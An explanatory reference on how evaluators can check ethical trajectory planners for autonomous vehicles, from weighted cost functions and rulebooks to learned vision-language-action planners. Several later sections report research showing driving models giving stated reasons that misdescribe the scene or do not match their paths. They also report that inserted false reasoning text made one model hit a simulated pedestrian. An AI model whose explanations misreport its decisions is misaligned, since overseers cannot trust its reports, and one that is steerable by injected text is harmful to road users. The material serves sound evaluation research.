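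*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* gives its principles equal weights as an example, without claiming that these are the right ones. It compares the planner with a selfish version, which minimises only the risk to its own occupants, and a standard version with no risk term. Judged by the 100 highest risks for each group, occupants were about as safe with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while vulnerable road users faced clearly lower risks. The results for harm from simulated collisions were less conclusive. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car, which the paper attributes partly to the small number of accidents.

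The thesis repeats the comparison with different weights (0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin) and also tests each principle alone. The "other road users" column below is the thesis's total for everyone outside the car minus its figure for vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Occupants | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (no risk term) | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
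| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (combined) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, reducing it by 1.91. Harm to the car's occupants rose by 0.51, and harm to other road users, presumably mostly in other vehicles, rose by 1.07. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car that the software controls, but about two-thirds of the extra harm fell on people who had neither bought the car nor chosen to ride in it. The trade may still be fair, but anyone approving the planner ought to know who bears the extra harm.

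These totals are small. Harm is the probability of a serious injury, so the figures for vulnerable road users amount to about 3.4 expected serious injuries with the selfish planner and 1.5 with the ethical one. A few collisions could account for the difference.

Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the standard one, because avoiding a collision protects both sides. The combined planner did about as well as the Bayes term alone, so with these weights the other two principles added little. Maximin, which aims to help whoever would be worst off, was worse for vulnerable road users when used alone than the selfish planner was, the opposite of what an evaluator would expect from the principles' names.

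An evaluator can also use the results to check one of the thesis's claims about compliance. Geisslinger argues that reducing the number of victims is compatible with the German ethics commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another if the software lowers everyone's risk to the same extent, and he considers this condition fulfilled. Compared with the standard planner, harm fell by 23% for occupants, 81% for vulnerable road users and 51% for other road users, so all three groups benefited, though not equally. A regulator might well prefer this result to an equal reduction, but would have to defend it on grounds other than this condition.

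Someone watching the cars would probably have missed all this. Geisslinger reports that in a single scenario the selfish and ethical planners' paths look almost the same, and the difference shows up only in the totals. In some scenarios, though, the car's position after two seconds would differ by more than 10 metres depending on which principle it followed, and an evaluator could save those as test cases.

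Outsiders can also repeat the experiment. The code is in a public repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which identifies the exact version of the scenarios and includes settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with a graphics processor and ten parallel processes, and the logs need 200 gigabytes. An evaluator who doubts a weight can change it and run everything again.

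Manufacturers can't easily object that the ethical terms take too much computing. Estimating risk and responsibility more than doubled the planning time per trajectory, but calculating the ethical cost itself accounted for only about 0.1% of the increase. A car that already estimates risk could distribute that risk according to almost any principle with negligible extra computing.

### Where the weights came from

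The planner's weights in the thesis come from an online survey. Each of nine questions asked respondents to choose between two options, which differed in how likely two people were to be harmed and how severely. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a program searches for the combination that best fits all nine. The planner uses the average weights for 247 respondents. For 80.6% of them, some combination fitted every answer, compared with about 7% for random answers. Four in five respondents were men, and most were German. Geisslinger doesn't claim that they represent society, and he calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus.

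The weights need to mean the same thing in the survey and in the car, no matter who should choose them, and here they don't quite. In one survey question, the greatest harm is 0.6 under one option and 1.0 under the other, and the survey counts the difference as 0.4. The planner raises both figures to a power before comparing them. With an exponent of 10, that difference becomes 0.994, while the difference between harms of 0.5 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.1 to 0.005. The planner therefore applies the respondents' weights to a different quantity from the one they were weighing. A larger and more representative sample would not fix this mismatch.

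### Looking for errors in the formula

An evaluator can check a cost function without running it. One simple method is to raise one person's risk, keep everything else the same and see whether the cost falls. If it does, the function favors putting that person at greater risk even when nobody benefits.

The responsibility term fails this check as the researchers first wrote it. The version of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that they posted in July 2022 and a later preprint both divide the Bayes term by the number of road users, *n*, but don't divide the responsibility term. Someone with risk *R* and responsibility *r* therefore adds

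*b* × *R* × (1/*n* − *r*)

to these two terms together. This is negative whenever *r* is greater than 1/*n*.

Suppose there are four road users, *b* is 1, and a pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.5 steps into the road. A risk to her of 0.010 adds 0.0025 through the Bayes term and subtracts 0.005 through the responsibility term, for a net of −0.0025. At a risk of 0.020, the net is −0.005. Doubling her risk therefore improves the trajectory's ranking, because lower totals rank higher. Yet the researchers say that their design ensures the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

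The problem grows with traffic. With 20 risks in the calculation, a responsibility above 0.05 is enough to reverse the sign. The planner assigns every motor vehicle a small responsibility, so the reversal could affect drivers who had done nothing wrong. The equality and maximin terms might cancel the effect in a particular case, but they weren't designed to.

In his thesis, Geisslinger warns that a badly scaled responsibility term would amount to punishing people, and he divides the term by *n* as well. The pedestrian's contribution is then *b* × *R* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*, which is always positive. In the example, it correctly rises from 0.00125 to 0.0025 as her risk doubles.

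The simulation results don't depend on this, because the researchers left responsibility out. An error in a preprint also doesn't prove that the software contains it. An evaluator would have to compare the journal article and the released code with the thesis before reporting a fault. The same applies when a manufacturer supplies a formula in a document.

The equality term has a related problem that dividing by *n* doesn't solve. In the close pass, the occupant's risk was 0.001 and the cyclist's was 0.009. If the occupant's risk rises to 0.003 and the cyclist's stays the same, the Bayes term increases from 0.005 to 0.006, but the equality term drops from 0.008 to 0.006. With equal weights, the total cost falls by 0.001. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making things more equal by making someone worse off and nobody better off.

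If the person with the lowest risk is put at more risk, the cost can fall whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on Bayes. This was therefore possible with the equal weights in the published simulation. It isn't possible with the survey weights of 0.12 for equality and 0.53 for Bayes, unless that person has a responsibility above about 0.55. A regulator could require that no increase in one person's risk lowers the cost if everything else stays the same.

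A third check concerns crowded streets. The researchers divide by *n* so that the balance between their principles won't depend on how many people are around, but they don't divide the cost of lost time. Suppose only the Bayes term counts, and waiting behind the cyclist carries no risk but adds 0.002 to the travel cost. If the only risks are the two from the close pass, their average is 0.005 and the car waits. Adding 18 near-zero risks from pedestrians on the far pavement lowers the average to 0.0005, so the car overtakes, although the cyclist is in as much danger as before.

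The maximum acceptable risk limits the harm from this effect, because the planner doesn't average that maximum across bystanders. An evaluator could test any planner for the effect by adding distant pedestrians to a simulated scene and checking whether the car passes the cyclist more closely or sooner.

### Ranking rules instead of adding costs

Some of these problems arise because a cost function lets any consideration outweigh any other if the numbers are large enough. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed an alternative called a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority. The planner scores how badly each trajectory breaks each rule. It compares trajectories on the highest-priority rule first and moves to the next one only if they tie.

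A rulebook for the cyclist might begin like this:

1. Keep the risk to any vulnerable road user at or below 0.006.
2. Minimise total risk.
3. Minimise delay.

The close pass breaks rule 1 by 0.003 and the wide pass doesn't break it at all, so the car takes the wide pass. If rules 1 and 2 changed places, it would choose the close pass. The list has no weights or exponents to decipher, so a member of the public could read it and object to the order.

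Strict priority can also produce absurd results. If rule 1 required the car to minimise the cyclist's risk, the car would accept any danger to its occupants to lower her risk from 0.0050 to 0.0049. Writing the rule as a limit avoids this, because both options then comply and the planner chooses between them by rule 2. But the planner's choices now depend heavily on the limit of 0.006, as they did on the weights before, so an evaluator has to ask who chose that limit. The evaluator should also look for rules that the designers left unranked, which rulebooks allow, and find out how the planner decides when two of them conflict.

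The Munich planner already contains a short ranking of this kind. It puts physical feasibility first, then avoiding a predicted collision, then meeting the risk limit, and the weighted costs last.

### Setting a minimum distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, takes another approach. It defines in formulas how a car must behave so that it won't be to blame for a crash. The best known gives the minimum distance to the vehicle in front. If both cars are travelling at speed *v*, it is

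*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ (2*B*) − *v*² ÷ (2*F*),

where *t* is the response time of the car behind, *a* is how hard it might still be accelerating during that time, *B* is how hard it will then brake at the least, and *F* is how hard the car in front might brake.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s², the first two parts come to 10.25 metres and the last to 25 metres. The result then depends on the braking that the designers assume for their own car:

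- With *B* at 4 m/s², the distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.
- With *B* at 6 m/s², it is 10.25 + 36.75 − 25, or 22 metres.

Both cars satisfy the formula, although one follows almost twice as closely as the other. The shorter distance is safe only if the car actually brakes at 6 m/s² or more. If a wet road limited its braking to 4 m/s², it would hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h. An evaluator therefore needs the assumed values and evidence that the brakes achieve them with the fleet's tyres and in the weather it drives in.

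A minimum distance is much easier to check than a cost function, because anyone with a measuring instrument can compare the actual gap with the required one. But it only determines who would be at fault. It doesn't divide risk between the people involved, so a car can't use it to choose between two trajectories that both comply. Geisslinger also objects to relying only on rules about responsibility, because early research suggests that cars could end up avoiding blame instead of preventing accidents. For instance, a car with the right of way might do too little to protect a cyclist who had misjudged a junction. For this reason, his own planner treats responsibility as one cost among several.

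| Form | What an evaluator can read | Numbers to ask for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost function | How much each consideration counts | Weights, exponents, typical size of each term | A term may have far more or less influence than its weight suggests |
| Rulebook | Which rule comes first | Limits within each rule | A trivial gain on a high rule can outweigh a large loss on a lower one |
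| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Which gap the car must keep | Assumed braking, acceleration and response time | Optimistic assumptions shorten the gap, and avoiding blame may replace avoiding harm |

A car could combine the forms by keeping a minimum distance at all times, ranking protecting life above comfort, and using weights for everything else.

### Newer planners

Researchers at the same university have since released faster open-source planning software that also samples and scores trajectories, and have used it to drive real vehicles on a test track. Tests on real vehicles include control errors, which the Munich simulation left out by assuming that the car follows its planned path exactly.

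Another recent proposal would have the planner consider risk from each road user's perspective as well as the car's. In the close pass, the planner would estimate how risky the gap looks to the cyclist, who may not know that the car has seen her. An evaluator could compare these estimates with what cyclists report about the same gaps.

Another recent design applies an explicit ethical cost during training, not when scoring trajectories on the road. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a penalty based on the probability and severity of collisions for the car and others. It learns to choose high-level targets for the car's movement, which conventional controllers then carry out. The developers replay rare, dangerous events more often during training so that the system doesn't learn mostly from uneventful driving. An evaluator can still read the penalty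 and apply the same checks to it, such as raising one person's risk to see whether the penalty falls. But these checks cover what the developers rewarded in training, and the trained system may have learned to do something else.

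## Checking a planner that has learned its behaviour

An evaluator can test a cost function by raising one person's risk and seeing whether the cost falls, but a planner trained end to end has no such formula. One neural network, or several trained together, turns camera images and other inputs directly into a path. Training sets the network's parameters, which may number in the billions. If the car leaves a cyclist 1.1 metres, that distance depends on all the parameters together, and no single one controls how much the cyclist's safety counts.

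*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes the industry as moving from separate perception, prediction and planning modules towards models of this kind. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Wayve, a British company whose software learns to drive from raw camera images without hand-written rules. The chipmaker NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. It takes in images and text, writes a short statement of what the car should do and why, then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Anyone can download its parameters, so researchers can experiment on it without NVIDIA's help.

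A company's published model may differ from the software in its cars. Before choosing a test, the evaluator needs to know which parts of the planner in the cars were learned and what other software can override them.

### Where the values come from

Engineers commonly train such a planner on recordings of human driving, adjusting its parameters until its paths come close to the drivers' paths. The training objective, or loss function, measures how far apart the two paths are. The choice of loss function can change how much room the car gives a cyclist.

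Suppose that 80% of the recorded drivers leave a cyclist 1 metre and 20% leave 1.5 metres, in scenes the network can't tell apart. The best single answer is the average, 1.1 metres, if the loss is the square of the error, and the median, 1 metre, if the loss is the size of the error. A planner that reproduces the whole range of human driving would leave 1 metre in four passes out of five. Both losses also penalise a path 20 centimetres too close to the cyclist and one 20 centimetres too far away equally. Chan and colleagues found the same assumption, that different errors are equally bad, in image recognition.

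The choice of recordings matters as much as the loss. For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) drew about 50,000 training samples from 61 kinds of driving situation. They sampled each kind in proportion to the square root of how often it occurred, so that common situations wouldn't swamp rare ones. If a collection held 90,000 samples of ordinary driving and 900 of overtaking cyclists, this method would raise the cyclists' share from 1% to 9%. The square root affects how much the network learns from encounters with cyclists, even though it doesn't look like an ethical weight.

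Recordings also capture drivers' local habits, such as Portland drivers' bias against black pedestrians waiting to cross. Gros and colleagues report that Wayve trained one of its models on 4,700 hours of driving in London. They add that engineers can't easily remove bad examples after training without disturbing what else the network has learned. An evaluator should therefore ask how many recordings cover each situation, where they come from, how the company sampled them and which drivers it left out.

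Some developers then add reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues used separate rewards for position, speed and formatting the answer correctly. None of these rewards measures anyone's safety, so a cyclist's protection would depend on how the recorded drivers treated cyclists.

A safety layer can also contain explicit values. This is rule-based software that rejects dangerous paths and can pass control to a simpler backup system. An evaluator can read its rules directly, but they may rarely affect what the car does. If the layer requires 1 metre of clearance and the network always leaves 1.1 metres, the layer never intervenes and the network alone determines the trade-off. The company should be able to report how often the layer intervenes, separately for cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles.

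### What inspection tools can show

| Tool | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and saliency maps, which mark the inputs the network draws on or is sensitive to | Whether the cyclist's part of the image figures in the calculation | Why it matters, or whether the path would differ without her |
| Probes, which are small programs trained to read a concept such as "cyclist" from the network's internal signals | Whether the information is present inside the network | Whether the planner uses it |
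| Counterfactual inputs, in which the evaluator changes one feature of the scene | Whether that feature affects the path | The effect in scenes nobody tried |
| Intermediate outputs, such as detected objects and predicted movements | What the system reports about the scene | Whether the path depends on that report |
| Written reasoning | A claim about the decision that the evaluator can test | Whether the claim is true |

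Song and colleagues used attention to examine a planner they had trained. Attention is the share each earlier input contributes at a given step of the network's calculation. In the final layer, while the planner was producing a path, camera images received 1.8% of the attention, the planner's own written reasoning 19.4%, and text giving the car's speed, recent movement and route 27.0%.

An input can receive a lot of attention and still make little difference, so the researchers also trained versions without some inputs. The full version scored 92.4 in simulated driving. A version with neither camera images nor reasoning scored 92.5, apparently by extending the car's recent movement into the next three seconds. When the researchers kept the images and reasoning but removed the text about speed, movement and route, the score fell to 79.2.

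The result shows that a high benchmark score isn't proof that a planner has detected a cyclist. Even the collision rates were similar, at 2.15% for the full version and 2.45% for the blind one. The result doesn't show that any commercial car drives blind, because these were research models and the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the car.

Probes and intermediate outputs have a different weakness, because the car's path may not depend on what they show. A screen may show a correctly detected cyclist while another part of the network produces the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that some designs produce text and path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. The evaluator should ask for a diagram showing which outputs feed into the path. If a probe finds the concept "cyclist", she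 can then suppress that internal signal and see whether the car still moves over.

### Whether stated reasons match the driving

A planner's written reasoning could be wrong about the scene, be inconsistent with the planned path, or have no influence on that path. It is attractive because it seems to supply the explanation that the parameters don't.

A model can describe a driving scene fluently and still get it wrong. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on 20,498 questions and answers about 19,200 driving images, under 17 conditions that include damaged images and no image at all. According to *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the result was that models may still give plausible answers when they can't see the road, using the wording of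 the question or general knowledge.

Yu and colleagues examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's statements by hand, along with the path that accompanied each one, from simulations reconstructed from real drives. They counted a statement as reliable if the scene supported it, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning was coherent. Fifty statements failed, and 43 of those made claims the scene didn't support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. The path matched the words for 74 of the 100 reliable statements, so just under half of all the pairs had a reliable statement and a matching path.

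The model's statements about following the vehicle ahead were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42 and those about yielding in 3 of 8. Eight cases is a tiny sample, but an evaluator would most want to trust the model's account of yielding, because that is when the car gives something up for another person. Mismatches were also a warning sign, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose the scenes for variety and one person labelled most of them, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

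To find out whether a model's stated reasoning influences its path, researchers have to change that reasoning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images fixed, edited each model's own reasoning and measured how far the path moved on average. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, since any new wording can shift the output a little. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the results for the three models they tested on 349 recorded driving events.

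| Model | Path change after deleting the reasoning | Path change after rewriting the stated decision | Path change after blanking the cameras | Stated left or right matched the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's words usually matched its path, but removing them changed the path more than reversing their meaning did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the meaning of its words, but its stated direction matched its path less than half the time. An evaluator who only compared words with paths would therefore have wrongly trusted AutoVLA over Alpamayo 1.5.

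Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak because even the largest effect for Alpamayo 1.5 was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison may be too harsh, since moving slightly right instead of slightly left could never change the path as much as blanking the cameras. An average shift of 0.64 metres is more than half of a 1.1-metre gap, though part of the shift may be along the road rather than towards the cyclist.

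The direction figures probably also overstate the mismatch. The researchers compared the stated direction with the side on which the path ended, so a correct statement that the car was moving left within its lane could count as a mismatch on a right-hand bend. Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they built software to detect mismatches. After they switched to measuring the path relative to the lane, the scores of all four language models they used as judges rose, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, where 1 is perfect.

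Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced the reasoning text of models driving in a simulator. The words of ORION, the fourth model in Manalu and colleagues' study, agreed with its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. But the text did not affect ORION's driving through its meaning. ORION planned to cover less distance in 82% of steps when the researchers inserted a passage that had accompanied braking, in 81% when they shuffled the words of that passage into nonsense, and in 90% when they inserted the word "depicts" over and over.

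Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. The researchers then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The model always stopped for this pedestrian without the inserted text, but with it the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian was in the middle of the road, the car hit them in three of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect.

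These trials illustrate a trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues point out. An evaluator can learn from the words if they help to produce the driving, but then a false sentence can cause a crash. A false sentence that has no influence on the driving is harmless to people on the road but useless to the evaluator.

The effects measured on Alpamayo 1.5 are probably upper bounds, because the model may rely more on text when images are unfamiliar. The researchers had access to its parameters, but licensing restrictions kept them from testing it on the kind of images NVIDIA had trained it on, which a fair test required.

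By contrast, when Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasoning in *CausalDriveBench*, its path didn't change at all, but they tried this on only one scene. The evidence as a whole suggests that the text has a moderate influence, which grows when the images are less clear.

Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models on questions about cause and effect. In one scene, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter if she stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was only −0.1, but with so few models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. The comparison doesn't prove that understanding and driving are unrelated, but it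 doesn't support inferring that a model drives well because it answers these questions well.

### A procedure for testing a stated reason

Suppose a car slows down and its model writes "slow down for the cyclist ahead". An evaluator with access to the model could test the explanation like this:

1. Run the original scene several times with different random settings, to see how much the speed varies anyway.
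2. Remove the cyclist and her shadow from every camera image. Keep the car's speed, recent movement and route the same, and let the model produce a new reason and path.
3. In another copy, remove something irrelevant of similar size, such as a litter bin, to check that editing an image doesn't change the driving by itself.
4. Restore the cyclist and feed the model's own sentence back through the editing software. The path should stay the same.
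5. Replace the sentence with a paraphrase, then with "the road is clear".

The results might look like this:

| Version of the scene | Speed after three seconds |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 to 21 km/h |
| Cyclist removed | 32 km/h |
| Litter bin removed | 20 km/h |
| Sentence paraphrased | 20 km/h |
| Sentence changed to "the road is clear" | 21 km/h |

In this invented case, the car slowed down because of the cyclist. The explanation is faithful because it names her, even though it had no effect on what the car did. Researchers often set a stricter standard, under which the reasoning must help to produce the action. A true explanation that didn't influence the action may still be enough for a crash investigator. Relying on such explanations in untested situations is riskier for a regulator, because nothing in the system's design ensures that they will be true.

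If a planner's explanation for slowing to 20 km/h is that a cyclist was there, but the car would have slowed to that speed anyway, the explanation is probably false. Song and colleagues found a similar failure when they swapped left and right in the record of a car's recent sideways movement. Their planner still produced correct arguments for a left turn but then planned a right turn, and every output they inspected contained a contradiction.

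A car may have two good reasons to slow down. If a cyclist is waiting at a red light, the car will still slow for the light when she is removed from the scene. The evaluator should then test the scene without the cyclist, without the red light, and without both before calling the explanation that the car slowed for her false.

The image editing also has to be good. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three editing methods, used the best one, and threw out scenes in which a clue remained, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle. In the scenes they kept, the models' output no longer mentioned the missing object, but the new path didn't always match the newly stated manoeuvre.

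The reason a planner gives for an action may be accurate and still leave out the trade-off. "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't show how much risk to the cyclist the planner would allow to save the passengers ten seconds. An evaluator can test for such trade-offs by changing one thing at a time, for instance by moving an oncoming van closer in steps and recording how much room the car leaves the cyclist.

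### How people respond to explanations

Most work on explanations for passengers aims to make them comfortable with the car. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) argue that explaining critical decisions can significantly increase public acceptance. They cite an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which feedback in several forms gave people a positive experience of a simulated self-driving car.

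A positive experience doesn't show that people can tell a true explanation from a false one. If false explanations reassure passengers as much as true ones, a company could raise trust without making its car safer or its explanations more accurate. To test this, researchers could show several groups the same rides with true explanations, false ones or none, and ask how much they trust the car. If people can tell the difference, trust should be lower in the group that heard false explanations. Some of the rides should include poor driving, because a good explanation ought to make people more worried about a car that passes cyclists too closely.

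Passengers could catch some errors in the car's explanation, such as a reference to a vehicle that isn't there, by looking out of the window. But they can't see whether the stated reason led the planner to choose its path. Cyclists are more exposed to a mistake and have less chance to notice it, because they usually hear no explanation.

### Explicit goals or learned driving

Gros and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on learned driving alone. They argue that a network without explicit ethical goals may put efficiency or convenience ahead of safety without anyone having chosen that priority. After a crash, the company would struggle to explain the network's decision in court, and the public can't easily correct the values behind it.

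Gros and colleagues propose a hybrid system, in which neural networks interpret the sensor data and an explicit goal function ranks the possible outcomes. The goal function would aim to minimise harm while drawing on moral duties, virtues and the point of view of the people affected. Researchers would ask the public which considerations matter and revise the function in rounds. Gros and colleagues accept that explicit systems handle large amounts of raw data poorly and that people have to keep the systems' rules up to date.

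Defenders of learned driving can reply, like the critics of disclosure, that performance matters most. In a system of separate modules, errors build up as each module passes its output to the next, and training the whole system together is meant to avoid that. Hand-written goals also miss situations their writers did not foresee.

Parts of Gros and colleagues' argument are weaker than their conclusion. The Wayve model they describe in detail, GAIA-1, generates video of driving scenes, so its opacity is weak evidence of how easily anyone could check a planner. They also claim that deep learning can't adapt to new situations, but evaluators can test this for each system and version. They note that learned systems have goal functions too, so the disagreement is about whether the goal function is used only during training or also to choose the car's path on the road.

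Inspection tools may narrow the gap. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a planner with a second network that rewarded it when its observations, reasoning and actions were consistent. By their measure, faithfulness was 4% higher than with the best existing method for aligning reasoning with action, and 18% higher than with training for accurate paths alone. The planner also responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare, artificially edited scenes.

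These are modest gains, and Foutter and colleagues concede that consistent reasoning doesn't prove the reasoning is faithful. A network could write flawless explanations and still calculate its path another way. Training it to satisfy a checker could even make unfaithful explanations harder to spot, so an outside evaluator should use tests the developer didn't train on.

A regulator can set a legal minimum for the explicit weight that a hybrid planner gives to a cyclist's injury, whereas an end-to-end planner has no such number to regulate. This advantage is limited because the explicit part of a hybrid, like the Munich planner, depends on networks that estimate where the cyclist is and what she will do. Even if the weight is fair, the planner will choose a path that is unfair to her if those networks underestimate her risk.

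Companies could combine the approaches by having a learned network propose twenty paths and an explicit cost function choose among them. The evaluator could then read the cost function's weights and examine the rejected paths, while the network would still supply the driving skill. A company could test whether this reduces safety by running the same network through the same scenes with and without the cost function, and publish the results for each type of road user.

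The explicit cost function also needs its own test, because it has little effect if the network proposes twenty nearly identical paths. An evaluator can double the weight on a cyclist's risk and see whether the car gives the cyclist more room.

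## Testing the vehicle's behaviour without access to its software

An evaluator who can't change a planner's weights can still measure how the car drives, set up situations in which it has to choose, and judge its choices by her own criteria. But she won't see the planner's estimates or the paths it rejected, so many sets of weights may be consistent with the same manoeuvre.

### Scoring a path against people's reasons

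*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, proposes a way to score the trajectories of any planner. It draws on meaningful human control, a philosophical idea with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned, such as a cyclist's wish for safety. The second, tracing, requires that others be able to trace responsibility for the system's conduct to an informed person. The score covers only tracking. Simulator experiments in Suryana's dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), suggest that measuring behaviour can capture parts of tracking but can't establish tracing by itself.

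The worked example comes from a real case in which Tesla's driver-assistance software stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, where overtaking is illegal, and a human driver overtook anyway. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. Three formulas rate the car from 0 to 1 at every moment:

- The policymaker's rating is 1 while the car keeps to its own side and falls as it moves further across the centre line.
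- The driver's rating is 1 until the car has spent too long close behind the cyclist, then falls with each further second.
- The cyclist's rating falls when the car comes too near, and falls further if it stays there too long.

All three decline exponentially, at a rate of 0.2 per metre or per second. The method averages each rating over the whole trajectory and combines the averages:

score = *B* × (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*D* + *w*₃*C*).

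*P*, *D* and *C* are the average ratings for the policymaker, driver and cyclist, and their weights add up to 1. The balance factor *B* is 1 when the weights are equal and shrinks as they become more unequal. The full version allows any number of people, each with several reasons.

| Trajectory | Result with equal weights | Weighting that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake with a small gap | Highest score | Strong priority for the driver |
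| Overtake with a medium gap | In between | None reported, apart from possible ties |
| Overtake with a large gap | In between | Strong priority for the cyclist |
| Stay behind the cyclist | Lowest score | Strong priority for the policymaker |

Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option ranks first. Suryana and colleagues point out that the small gap breaks the law, and they don't claim it is the right choice. They also leave open how to set the weights.

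### What outsiders can check in a published formula

The formulas partly explain the seemingly odd result that equal weights favour the pass with the least room. Suppose the car is one metre across the centre line and one metre from the cyclist. Moving half a metre further out lowers the policymaker's rating from 0.82 to 0.74. If the cyclist starts to feel crowded at 8 metres, the value the Delft researchers used in a companion paper, the same move raises her rating only from 0.25 to 0.27. With equal weights, the loss is about three times the gain.

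Equal weights also give the driver's impatience more influence than the law. On this road, the policymaker's rating can't fall below 0.50, even if the car drives along the far edge, 3.5 metres over the line. The driver's rating falls to 0.14 after ten seconds of excess waiting and keeps falling. Both ratings use a rate of 0.2, one per metre and the other per second, although the two units aren't comparable. The researchers acknowledge that a police officer may regard crossing a solid line as simply illegal, however far over it the car goes.

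Averaging also hides brief dangers. If the cyclist's rating is 0.25 for two seconds and 1 for the rest of a ten-second trajectory, her average is 0.85. If the trajectory lasts twenty seconds, her average is 0.93, although the car came just as close to her. An evaluator who uses the score should fix the length of time it covers and record the lowest rating alongside the average.

The balance factor shows how an outsider can find a mistake. With three people, the published equation is

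*B* = (1 − √[average of (*w* − ⅓)²] ÷ √[sum of (⅓)²]) × (smallest weight ÷ ⅓).

For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the paper reports a *B* of 0.487. But the equation's first square root is 0.189 and its second is 0.577, so *B* should be (1 − 0.189 ÷ 0.577) × 0.6, or about 0.404. Leaving out the division by 0.577 gives 0.487, so the researchers may have calculated the example without it. Suryana repeats the equation and the 0.487 in the June 2026 dissertation. The recalculation is this reference's own, and it can't show whether the researchers intended the equation or the example.

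The mismatch doesn't affect which trajectory ranks first, because *B* depends only on the weights and multiplies all four scores by the same number. For the same reason, *B* can't do much to protect anyone. It is meant to discourage ignoring a person, but if the cyclist's weight were 0.01, the four trajectories would rank in the same order with or without *B*. If the weight were exactly zero, every trajectory would score zero and the method couldn't rank them.

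*B* would matter if a regulator set a pass mark. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a perfect trajectory would score 0.487 by the paper's figure and 0.404 by its equation. If the pass mark were 0.45, the trajectory would pass only if the regulator used the figure. Nobody could have noticed the difference if the researchers had published only the equation, so a regulator should ask manufacturers for a worked example with every formula they submit.

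Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use the score when approving vehicles, without seeing the source code. The authorities would still need the planner's candidate trajectories, which normally only the company has. An outsider could instead film the car, score the path it took and compare that path with alternatives she draws up. She would learn whether the path suited the people affected, but not why the car took it.

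### A monitor that checks the car as it drives

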